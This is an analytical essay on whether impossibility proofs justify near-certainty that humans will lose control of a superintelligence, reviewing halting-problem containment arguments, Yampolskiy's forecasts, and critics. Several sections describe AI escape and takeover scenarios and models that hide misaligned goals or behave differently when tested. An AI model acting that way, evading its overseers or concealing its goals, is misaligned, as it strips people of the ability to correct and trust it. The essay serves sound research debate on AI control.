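# How much credence an in-principle impossibility argument about AI control should confer

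## What is claimed to be impossible, and what a credence in it means

Some researchers argue that people cannot, even in principle, keep control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. These researchers claim that no method would work, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued this for years. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) concluded that we cannot find a safe design because "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist".

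Yampolskiy also gives some of the highest probabilities of disaster. Business Insider reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next hundred years at 99.9%, and contrasted this with the 5% suggested by a survey of 2,700 AI researchers. In 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman introduced him with a higher figure, 99.99% "and many more nines" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). A June 2026 VladTV interview was titled *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*.

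These numbers depend on more than the mathematics. The theorems behind the argument have the form "no procedure can do such-and-such for every program", while the forecast is that we will almost certainly lose control and die as a result. To get from the theorem to the forecast, a reader has to accept that the theorem is correct, that real AI systems meet its definitions, that the lack of a guarantee will lead to an actual failure, that the failure will happen within the hundred years, and that it will be fatal. A reader can fully accept the theorem and still doubt any of the later steps.

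### Credence and proof

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who holds a thousand separate claims at a credence of 0.999 each should expect about one of them to be false. At 0.9999, they should expect about one false claim in ten thousand, and each further nine cuts the expected share of false claims to a tenth. That level of reliability is hard to reach when reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

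A proof establishes a conditional statement: if these axioms and definitions hold, then this conclusion follows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks mathematics offers "something closer to certainty than is possible in any other area" of inquiry, as he wrote in a comment on his blog (Aaronson, in *Incompleteness ex machina*). That certainty applies only to the conditional statement. The reader still has to judge whether the proof contains a mistake, and whether the axioms and definitions hold for the thing he or she cares about. The risk of a mistake is negligible for a theorem that generations of mathematicians have checked, or that a computer has verified line by line. Checking the proof can't show whether the axioms and definitions hold, because that depends on how well the definitions fit the world.

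So even a reader who finds no fault in an impossibility proof ends up with a probability rather than certainty. Yampolskiy accepts at least part of this, since his paper includes the remark that people can have only "probabilistic confidence" that mathematical proofs are correct. He uses the remark against those who hope to prove an AI safe, but it applies equally to a proof that no AI can be safe.

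### Two senses of "impossible"

The word "impossible" causes some of the confusion. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, distinguishing two uses of it. It can mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility, conditional on specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky added that he had always used it in the second sense. His post *Shut up and do the impossible* lists things he had called impossible in this looser sense when he was younger, including proving an AI correct and finding a precise theory of intelligence.

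The two usages call for different evidence. "I can't see any way" describes what the speaker knows. It gains weight as more people look hard and find no method, but one working method would overturn it. A proof, if it applies, also covers methods that nobody has tried, so only a proof can support the phrase "in principle". Yudkowsky warned that an impossibility claim is very strong because it covers every approach that anyone will ever think of.

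Yampolskiy says he is trying to show that control is mathematically impossible, but his case also relies on nobody having seen a way to do it. Alongside the proofs, he points out that nobody has a control mechanism that would scale to superintelligence, or even an idea for a prototype. He combines the two kinds of argument in his interviews too. In a transcript of the programme *Triggernometry* from The Singju Post (2026), he argues that more money or time would make no difference because control is impossible, and also that nobody even claims to know how to achieve it.

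Yampolskiy's favourite comparison is between lasting control of a superintelligence, which he calls a "perpetual safety machine", and a perpetual motion machine. It does not fit neatly into either of Yudkowsky's senses of "impossible". Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, and they trust those laws because of an enormous body of experiment. The comparison would justify the same confidence only if a comparable law ruled out such control. The nearest candidates are theorems about computer programs.

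### Two theorems about programs

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. For example, a program might work through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops requires settling Goldbach's conjecture. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure answers the halting question correctly for every program and every input. Computer scientists call such a yes-or-no question undecidable.

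Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s. By Rice's theorem, any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. For instance, no procedure can tell for every possible password checker whether it accepts exactly one password.

Both results concern a procedure that must work in every case. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) notes that the halting result still leaves many individual programs predictable. A program that prints one word and ends, for example, will clearly halt. The paper then replaces "halts" with "harms humans" and shows that a perfect harm-detector would also solve the halting problem. It concludes that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem. Containment in this sense is narrower than control. It means a strategy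 that blocks a machine from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise.

### Four claims that run together

Between "no single algorithm" and "we are almost certainly doomed" there are at least four different claims:

1. No general test can tell, of every AI, whether it is safe.
2. Nobody can guarantee the safety of any particular AI.
3. Every superintelligence will escape control at some time.
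4. The escape will be catastrophic.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a "safe" dog is one that stays in its garden. No rule predicts, for every dog and every fence, whether the dog will get out, yet an owner can be quite sure that an elderly dachshund will stay behind a two-metre wall. If walls can fall down and visitors can leave gates open, no owner can be sure of any dog, but plenty of dogs will still never get out. And even if every dog eventually got out, most would come home without biting anyone.

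The same gaps exist for AI. People can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and Yampolskiy regards such a program as fully controllable, so a particular program can have a guarantee even though there is no general test. He denies the guarantee only for harder cases, above all a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Rice's theorem does not settle that case. It applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, so using it to show that safety is undecidable assumes that some programs are safe. That assumption leaves open whether any superintelligent program is among them.

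Alfonseca and colleagues use an everyday example to caution against inferring "certain escape" from "no guarantee". Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, yet people open apps all day without incident. Alfonseca and colleagues add that it is not obvious whether this practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is more confident. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), Ng grants that nobody controls an AI perfectly, but says the same is true of aeroplanes, which the wind pushes about. Early aircraft crashed and killed people, and engineers learned from the crashes until flying was safe enough.

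Yampolskiy replies that comparisons of this kind assume a second chance. Someone whose bank account is hacked can change the password, but after one mistake by a superintelligence there may be nobody left to learn from it. This is a serious point against Ng, because aviation became safe by learning from crashes. Having no second chance makes an escape more likely, since engineers usually improve things by trial and error, and it makes an escape worse, but it does not make one certain. Yampolskiy's argument for certainty is a separate one with its own difficulties. He told Fridman that people can "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely.

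Yampolskiy is less absolute about the step from escape to catastrophe than his headline numbers suggest. He writes in the 2022 paper that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk"; it means that people are no longer in charge. He compares people in such a future to babies, whose parents keep them much safer than they could keep themselves. On the podcast he compared them to animals in a zoo, and he plainly does not regard this as a good outcome. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on the definition. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines a catastrophic outcome as any state from which there is no return to the states one wants. By that definition, a comfortable but permanent zoo is a catastrophe for anyone who did not want to live in it. The 99.9% figure, however, refers to extinction, so it does not cover this outcome.

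These claims are easy to confuse, and the 2022 paper moves from one to another within a single section. Yampolskiy sets out to show that safety and control cannot both be attained "with 100% certainty", which is a claim about guarantees. One paragraph earlier, he describes humanity as facing "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". His proof is only for the claim about guarantees, so a reader with a credence of 0.999 in the second claim needs other grounds for that confidence.

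### The event and the argument

Let X be the event that people lose control of a superintelligence within a stated period. The period has to be part of the definition. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy civilization, Yampolskiy first asked what the timeframe was. X is close to claim 3, but it requires only one superintelligence to escape, whereas claim 3 covers all of them, and it sets a deadline. X also cannot happen unless somebody builds a superintelligence. Yampolskiy usually states this condition in his warnings ("If we create general superintelligences"), and a credence in X is conditional on it.

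X does not specify what happens afterwards. If extinction comes through loss of control, its probability is the probability of X multiplied by the probability of extinction given X. A 99.9% probability of extinction then requires both to be at least 99.9%, or about 99.95% each if they are equal. The forecast is therefore more demanding than it looks, regardless of how good the argument for X is.

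Let A be the proposition that a given impossibility argument is free of error and applies to the real case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observed in *Probing the Improbable* that when an expert calculates the probability of an outcome, the result is conditional on the expert's argument being correct. The underlying theory or the model of the problem may be flawed, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. The paper was concerned with very small probabilities, and used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case, but the same point applies to probabilities very close to 1. A reader given a figure of 99.9% therefore has to ask whether it is a credence in X or a credence in X given A.

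A has to be assessed separately for each argument, and one can be much surer that an argument is free of error than that it applies. The halting problem proof is almost certainly free of error, so the doubt is all about whether it applies. Application can also depend on how strictly a theorem defines its terms. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one whose users assume it is accurate, and a human-level system can solve every instance of a task that a human can provably solve. They extend the result to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities. They also state that the result holds for these strict definitions, and that looser versions of the three properties could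 well be compatible and might still be useful in practice. One can therefore be certain of the theorem and still be unsure whether it constrains any system that a company will sell.

Brcic and Yampolskiy took a similar view of the wider literature. They surveyed impossibility results relevant to AI and found that some were too specific, or rested on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. Their table lists most of the classical theorems as proven with a plain "yes". The entry for the uncontrollability of AI, Yampolskiy's own argument, has a "yes" with a mark for lack of rigour and the note "under degenerate conditions". That admission from the argument's main proponent is hard to reconcile with a credence in A anywhere near 0.999.

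Even a high credence in A supports X only if the argument's conclusion is X or implies X. An argument for claim 1 can be flawless and fully applicable and still leave X open, because people might build one of the systems they can check. If A is false, control of a superintelligence may be possible, but people may still lose it through haste, theft or a badly run laboratory, and a credence in X has to include that possibility.

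## The case for near-certainty

People who think losing control of a superintelligence is almost certain have several arguments. They use the most rigorous ones to conclude that no one can guarantee its safety. With the more ambitious ones, they try to show that it would escape control whatever anyone did, which a credence near 1 requires.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues give the most rigorous proof. They treat a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that takes a description of the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to what it computes. Containing it requires two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" if it will not. Control(R, D) blocks the run if the result is "true" and allows it if the result is "false". In this proof, "control" means only blocking or allowing a run in this way.

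All the difficulty lies in Harm. It must always finish, it must be right about every program and every input, and it must foresee harm without causing any, so it cannot simply let the program loose and watch. The proof supposes that somebody has written such a function and derives a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I. If that run ever finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a routine that harms humans in a finite time.
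3. Running T on I hurts nobody, because it is pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I. If T runs for ever, the harmful routine never starts.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "true" means that T halts on I, and "false" means that it does not.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can, so Harm cannot exist.

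Suppose, for example, that T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. HaltHarm is then deadly if the conjecture is false and harmless otherwise, so a perfect harm test would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question equivalent to whether some program halts.

The theorem so far concerns programs in general, and a reader may object that nobody would build HaltHarm. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs any program given its description. They also assume that its input can include anything such a computer could run, and that at least one of its possible operations harms humans. The first assumption is hard to reject. Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal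 machine, and a superintelligence that could not run arbitrary programs would lack an ability that such a man has. Given these assumptions, the superintelligence can do what HaltHarm does, so no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

Building only programs that people can check would avoid the impossibility result, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not do what people wanted from it. Engineers already use formal verification to prove that software meets its specification in safety-critical work such as train scheduling, but the method works only for very restricted programs and inputs. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, a superintelligence would need a full programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. People also could not reliably reserve the strictest restrictions for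 superintelligent machines, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program is superintelligent.

The paper illustrates the practical difficulty with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting, where size is the number of states in a very simple machine. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had identified the busy beaver only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. Any single size may be solvable, but the method has to grow more complex without limit as the machines grow. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would be harder still,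 though this is an analogy and not part of the proof.

If the argument succeeds, it establishes the first of the four claims distinguished earlier, that no general test can correctly judge the safety of every AI. The conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of a particular superintelligence requires the further premise that this machine is among the cases that defeat the test, and critics of the reduction focus on that gap. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best people can hope for is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. Anyone who is nearly certain of disaster therefore has to explain why an arbitrarily small error rate would not be small enough.

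### Safety or control, but not both

Yampolskiy tries to show that the trouble lies in the goal itself. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and he takes the hardest version of it, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Solving that version would solve the easier ones, he reasons, and technical progress will force people to face it eventually. He then distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

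- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from some exercise.

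Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control uses the one-word order "Disobey!" An AI fails to do as it was told whether it disobeys this order or obeys it, because obeying it means disobeying. Yampolskiy models the order on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on the self-referring sentence in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He distinguishes it from an order that is merely unfulfillable, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following "Disobey!" breaks the order.

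Delegated control fails for a simpler reason: the AI makes the decisions, not people. Yampolskiy argues that it is also unsafe. He criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown wiser together. In his view, present-day humanity would find the values of this improved humanity unacceptable, so the AI would have to rewire or replace the people who now exist. The improved humanity might even decide that it is wrong to have children, and die out. An adviser with exactly our present values would avoid the conflict, but Yampolskiy thinks it would not be much use.

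The two remaining types lie between these extremes, and on his account each trades some safety for some control or the reverse. He writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

The "Disobey!" proof is valid, but it shows only that no system can obey every conceivable order, which is equally true of a well-trained soldier or a voice-operated lawnmower. An AI that failed to make sense of "Disobey!" could still stop when told to, so people would not have lost control of it. The argument about delegation is more serious, because people might gradually hand their decisions over to a system that decides better than they do. But it depends on any difference in values being dangerous, and people trust doctors and pilots whose values differ somewhat from their own.

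Yampolskiy supports the proof with results from other fields. If controlling an AI requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem, then control is impossible too. From control theory, he takes a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. People trying to regulate a superintelligence would therefore need a model of something far more intelligent than they are. He also quotes Ashby's point that regulators that work by correcting errors, such as thermostats, can never be 100% efficient. A thermostat detects changes in the weather outside only through the room's departures from the set temperature, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would have no information to act on. Such theorems rule out perfect regulation, but an imperfect thermostat can still keep a house comfortable for decades.

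He adds a dilemma about malicious users. If they can direct the AI, it is dangerous. If the AI refuses to let them, it is judging its users, and everyone else has also lost some control over it.

Together, these arguments support the second claim, that nobody can guarantee the safety of a particular superintelligence while keeping people in charge of it. Yampolskiy allows that people might trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could "present only a limited degree of risk". His case for near-certain disaster therefore depends on a further premise, that where the possible harm is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is defensible as a standard for what people should accept, but it is wrong as a statement about probability, since a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone is much safer than one with a 99% chance.

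### What testing cannot cover

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has an argument that applies to AI systems already in use. It concerns large language models, the programs that learn from vast amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. He published a proof in the journal *AI & Society* and explained it to general readers in a 2025 *Scientific American* article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

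Developers judge these models from samples of their behaviour. They try to provoke a model into misbehaving (red teaming), or study how its internal parts relate to one another. But users can type anything and put a model into any number of situations, so the tests cover a tiny part of what it may encounter. Researchers cannot safely test some of the most important conditions. No model has ever held real power over humanity, so they can only simulate that situation and hope the result carries over.

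Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Until then, both rules produce the same behaviour, so no observation could tell them apart. Further tests would eliminate some bad rules, but infinitely many others would still fit everything observed. Arvan thinks that research into a model's inner workings has the same weakness, because it too extrapolates from limited evidence.

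If he is right, no amount of testing can guarantee that a particular language model is safe, which is the second claim applied to a whole class of real machines. It does not follow that the model will misbehave. Every recorded sunrise fits the rule that the sun will rise each morning until next Tuesday and then stop, yet nobody expects it to stop. To assign a high probability to disaster, we need a reason to think that models actually learn rules that fit the tests but lead to misbehavior later.

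Arvan and Yampolskiy each offer such a reason. Arvan argues that a system with goals its developers would reject does best by hiding them, so the developers would probably find out too late. Yampolskiy appeals to selection in an interview with Triggernometry. He says developers modify or replace the models that fail safety tests, so the models that remain are those that pass, including any that recognise a test and behave differently during it. Unlike the sunrise case, this argument describes a process that could produce the bad rule. It makes hidden misbehaviour more likely but does not show that such misbehaviour is almost certain.

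Arvan's conclusion is also milder than Yampolskiy's. He thinks people can get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI as they do from one another, through police, armies and social pressure. Anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain must also argue that these methods would fail against a superintelligence. That is plausible, since policing fails when the police are completely outwitted, but Arvan's proof does not show it.

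### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy then asks why anyone assumed that control was possible. He writes in his 2022 paper that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before putting resources into it, and that AI safety researchers skipped this step. He searched for a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a highly capable AI, and found none.

Yampolskiy found optimism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested that machines that learn human preferences by observing people might be the beginning of a solution. The researcher Tobias Baumann had pointed out that designers can choose an AI's structure and goals, and need only one approach that works. Yampolskiy treats these as personal opinions, but acknowledges that earlier writers who thought control impossible had not offered proofs either.

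Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, makes the same point in *The Control Problem* (2023). He recalls that David Hilbert spent three decades on a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics and declared "We must know. We will know!" By then Gödel had proved the theorem that defeated the programme. Ellen notes that the funder Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions of dollars on technical research that presupposes a solution exists, and he suggests spending a few million on finding out whether one does.

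This is good advice about research, and medicine applies the same principle by requiring a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But a regulator who rejects an untested drug has not concluded that it is 99.9% likely to kill. Likewise, the burden-of-proof argument establishes none of the four claims. It is a practical argument that if the builders must guarantee safety and nobody can, they should not build, whatever the exact probability of disaster. Yampolskiy even writes, before presenting his own proof, that nobody yet knows "with any degree of confidence" whether the control problem is solvable. That remark supports demanding proof from the builders much better than it supports a forecast of near-certain disaster.

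### Outmatched by definition

An argument can justify a forecast only if it concludes that control will fail, not just that nobody can guarantee it. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, claims to derive that conclusion from definitions alone. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Controlling it requires limiting what it can do, and anyone who does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled a superintelligence would therefore be both less intelligent than it and at least as intelligent, which is a contradiction. Rudnick concludes that no possible world contains a controlled superintelligence.

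The argument depends on the premise that only an equal or superior intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick knows that this isn't true of intelligences in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which is much less intelligent than an ant, infects ants and takes over their muscles, making them climb to a high leaf and bite down on it before they die. Rudnick answers that his premise concerns only superintelligences, and that nobody has shown that a fungus can control one.

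The reply keeps the premise consistent with the ants but removes the best reason for believing it. If less intelligent things can sometimes limit more intelligent ones, the definition of "superintelligence" alone cannot rule out their limiting a superintelligence. Ruling that out would require knowing something about superintelligences in particular. If the premise were true, the argument would go beyond the third claim and show that a superintelligence would be out of control from the moment it existed, without needing to escape later. It would still not show whether the result would be catastrophic.

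Yampolskiy relies on a looser form of the same intuition. When one of the Triggernometry hosts suggested that squirrels could not indefinitely control humans, he liked the example and added that the squirrels would lose control "very quickly". The analogy is persuasive, but squirrels did not design humans, train them or choose what they would want. Optimists about control place most of their hopes in people's ability to do these things with AI.

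### Machinery that looks after itself

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, has developed an argument that would apply even to an AI that wanted to keep people safe. Ellen, who learned it from him, sets it out in *The Control Problem*. The argument concerns what he calls self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning machines that maintain themselves and produce their own replacement parts, and no longer need humans for either. A fully automated economy would qualify.

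Ellen describes control as a loop. The system detects what is happening, models it, simulates the results of its actions, compares them with its goals and corrects its course. Each step misses something. Sensors pick up only some of the system's effects on the world, no model includes every relevant variable, and small errors in a chaotic environment can grow into large ones. The system will therefore always have side effects that it neither detects nor corrects.

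The next part of the argument is evolutionary. Components wear out, and the machinery replaces them with parts and code that vary over time. Some variants happen to have side effects that help them persist, for instance by making their surroundings better suited to producing more of them, and these variants become more common. This can happen without any person or AI intending it. Landry and Ellen call the process substrate-needs convergence, because the selection favours whatever the machines' physical material needs. They contrast it with the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, in which an AI deliberately gathers resources because they are useful for almost any goal.

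Machines and humans need different surroundings. Ellen's example is the silicon chip. Manufacturing one involves temperatures above 1,400 °C, while computation runs best in extreme cold, and humans can't survive either. He concedes that machines could control heat and pressure locally, but he worries that countless other conditions would shift in the machines' favour without anyone tracking them, until people could no longer live on the planet.

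Ellen separates two conclusions that writers on this subject often merge. "Uncontainability" means that nobody can establish a valid upper limit on the risk of human extinction, which falls under the second claim, about guarantees. "Convergence" means that the probability of extinction approaches certainty over time. The argument for convergence supports a stronger conclusion than any other argument in the case. If it works, it establishes both the third claim, that control fails, and the fourth, that the failure kills everyone.

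The argument's crucial premise, and the one most in need of support, is that selection will overcome every attempt to correct for it, including attempts by a superintelligence that understands the danger. Establishing this requires showing that some side effects always escape correction and that those effects accumulate in a lethal direction faster than anyone can reverse them. Ellen acknowledges that his post includes no formal reasoning, so readers cannot check this step as they can check the proof about halting. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary Ellen helped to edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true, although its author reports having become less sceptical while studying it.

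Timing also makes it harder to use the argument to support Yampolskiy's figures. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Even if extinction within 500 years were certain, the probability of it happening in the first century could be modest.

### The numbers and the reasons for them

Yampolskiy has not put a single figure on the danger, or at least the media have not reported a single one. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave the highest in April 2024, with eight nines. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave a lower one in September 2026. These two and the figures mentioned earlier compare as follows:

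| Date | Source | Probability | Time frame | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | TechRadar | 99.999999% | None in the headline | Humanity wiped out |
| 2024 | Business Insider | 99.9% | 100 years | Humanity wiped out |
| 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | 99.99% "and many more nines" (the host's words) | "Eventually" | All humans killed |
| June 2026 | VladTV | 99.9% | None in the title | Humanity wiped out |
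| September 2026 | Axios | 99.99% | None given | "Doom", which can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or loss of control |

The figures 99.9% and 99.999999% were both attributed to Yampolskiy in the same year, but the second implies a chance of survival a hundred thousand times smaller. If the numbers had been calculated, one would expect them to agree more closely. They make more sense as different ways of saying "almost certainly".

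When Fridman asked him for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy replied by describing the task. People would have to write the most complex software ever, get it right on the first attempt with "zero bugs", and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. This restates his comparison with a perpetual motion machine more concretely, and it is his main argument for going from "no guarantee" to "certain failure". The argument assumes that a single bug is enough to lose control. Software that runs aircraft and power stations also has bugs, but most are harmless or leave time for a repair.

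Yampolskiy also argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders have to protect an unlimited number of weak points, while an attacker needs to find only one. He thought that, as of 2024, people had managed to turn every large language model against its developers' intentions. Fridman objected that an unintended answer does not come close to ending civilisation. Yampolskiy agreed, but said that the damage from a failure is proportional to what the system can do, so a chatbot's failures do little harm and a superintelligence's would do more.

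These reasons concern the loss of control. To argue that this would lead to extinction, he relies mainly on the AI's indifference to people. An AI would not need to hate people, he said on Triggernometry. It might want to cool the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and everyone would freeze as a side effect. It might also want to remove a species capable of building a rival superintelligence. He called these examples hypothetical because he thinks nobody can foresee what a more intelligent system will do. His point was that developers do not know how to make an AI care whether humans survive. To conclude from this that extinction is nearly certain, one has to add that almost every goal such a system might have would lead it to kill everyone.

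Yampolskiy's belief in unpredictability makes his near-certainty of extinction hard to defend. He answers that one can predict the result of a chess game against a much stronger player without predicting the moves. But that result is predictable because a chess program is trying to win at chess. To predict human extinction in the same way, one would have to know that the AI's goals require it or at least leave no room for people, and he insists that nobody knows what those goals will be. When one of the hosts asked whether a superintelligence might keep humans as well-fed pets, he answered, "It could happen." A 99.9% probability of extinction leaves one chance in a thousand for that outcome and all other futures in which people survive, and TechRadar's figure leaves one in a hundred million.

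## The view that the theorems leave control of particular systems open

Some critics of the halting argument accept the theorem but deny that it covers the machines people would build. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) raised this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a month after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared. Many popular summaries had presented the paper as proof that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER pointed out, people should stop putting resources into formal verification and AI safety, because both fields would be attempting the impossible.

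### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can judge every program, but engineers only need to judge the particular program they are working on, which they or their colleagues usually wrote. As CSER notes, researchers have even proved that an entire operating system does what its specification requires. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

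A single question cannot be undecidable. Whether a particular program will ever harm anyone, for example, has a yes or no answer, so one of two trivial procedures, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", is correct for that program. The hard part is knowing which, and the halting theorem does not establish how hard that is in any given case.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no list of passed tests can do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, show that clever guessing does not remove Turing's limit. An AI trained on every known exploit would find flaws faster, but if it had to stop searching after a number of steps it could compute in advance, it would still wrongly clear infinitely many flawed programs.

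The busy beavers that Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty have since become an example for both sides. Settling the five-state case meant deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants wrote many small programs called deciders, each of which recognised one kind of endless behaviour and could answer "unknown" for everything else. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) lists every machine's status, based on a computer-checked proof. The participants neither found nor needed a general method, but the project took two years for machines with only five states.

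Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program. CSER replied that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. It added that being able to run any program is different from running programs arbitrarily. A person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to work through.

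The first reply has become harder to accept because AI agents now routinely write and run code, and preventing this would make them much less useful. The second reply is stronger, and web browsers suggest how to build on it. A browser runs whatever code a page contains, and its makers restrict what that code can touch instead of trying to predict what it will do. Attackers find holes in these restrictions, and engineers patch them. So people can confine a program without predicting its behavior, although browsers give no assurance that the confinement would hold against a superintelligence.

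CSER noted that it had answered only the claim that prediction is impossible in principle. It said that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and called this "a great potential source of risk".

### Building from checked parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend trying to build only the kinds of program that people can check. They imagine a "judge", a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. No program can determine, for every AI, whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. But they emphasize that this result is about arbitrary AIs ("the keyword here is arbitrary"). Builders can start with a few components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it,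 which gives them an unlimited family of systems with that property.

Always halting is one example of such a property. Each layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then applies a simple function, so it always finishes. A stack of any finite number of these layers therefore also always finishes. This follows from how the network is built, so nobody has to look inside the trained network to know it.

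Halting makes other questions decidable too. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could run the network on each of them and show every output to the judge. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10^301 possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as the system produces it, and replacing any output that fails with a stock reply that passes. Every reply from the combined system then passes the judge's test, whatever the network has learned.

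This approach depends entirely on the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge has already been written, and they acknowledge that writing it would be the main difficulty in practice. A judge for the rule "the answer must be a number between 0 and 1" is trivial to write, but a judge for "this email will not help to start a war" would have to predict what the email's readers will do, which is very close to the task that Alfonseca and colleagues gave to their Harm function.

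The guarantee of halting is also easy to lose. A chatbot stops because its developers limit the length of its replies. An agent is typically a chatbot that another program calls repeatedly while it uses tools, and that outer loop may have no limit. Melo and colleagues want builders to add one, for example a counter that forces the whole system into a final state. The limit has to be low enough to be useful, so they suggest something on the scale of 2^80 (about a million billion billion) rather than 2^1,000,000. They also suggest perhaps 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

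They stress that a decidable question can still have an unwelcome answer, since a system that always halts may be misaligned, and builders could use the same methods to make one that is provably misaligned. They leave applying their construction to large language models for future work. So they have shown that the undecidability theorem is compatible with provably well-behaved systems, but not that any such system would be a superintelligence.

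### What a gatekeeper can certify

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out where the boundary lies. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what it allows and another for what it forbids, and it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Pérez-Acle asks whether the two rulebooks can together cover every program, and considers three rules:

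| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a certain forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
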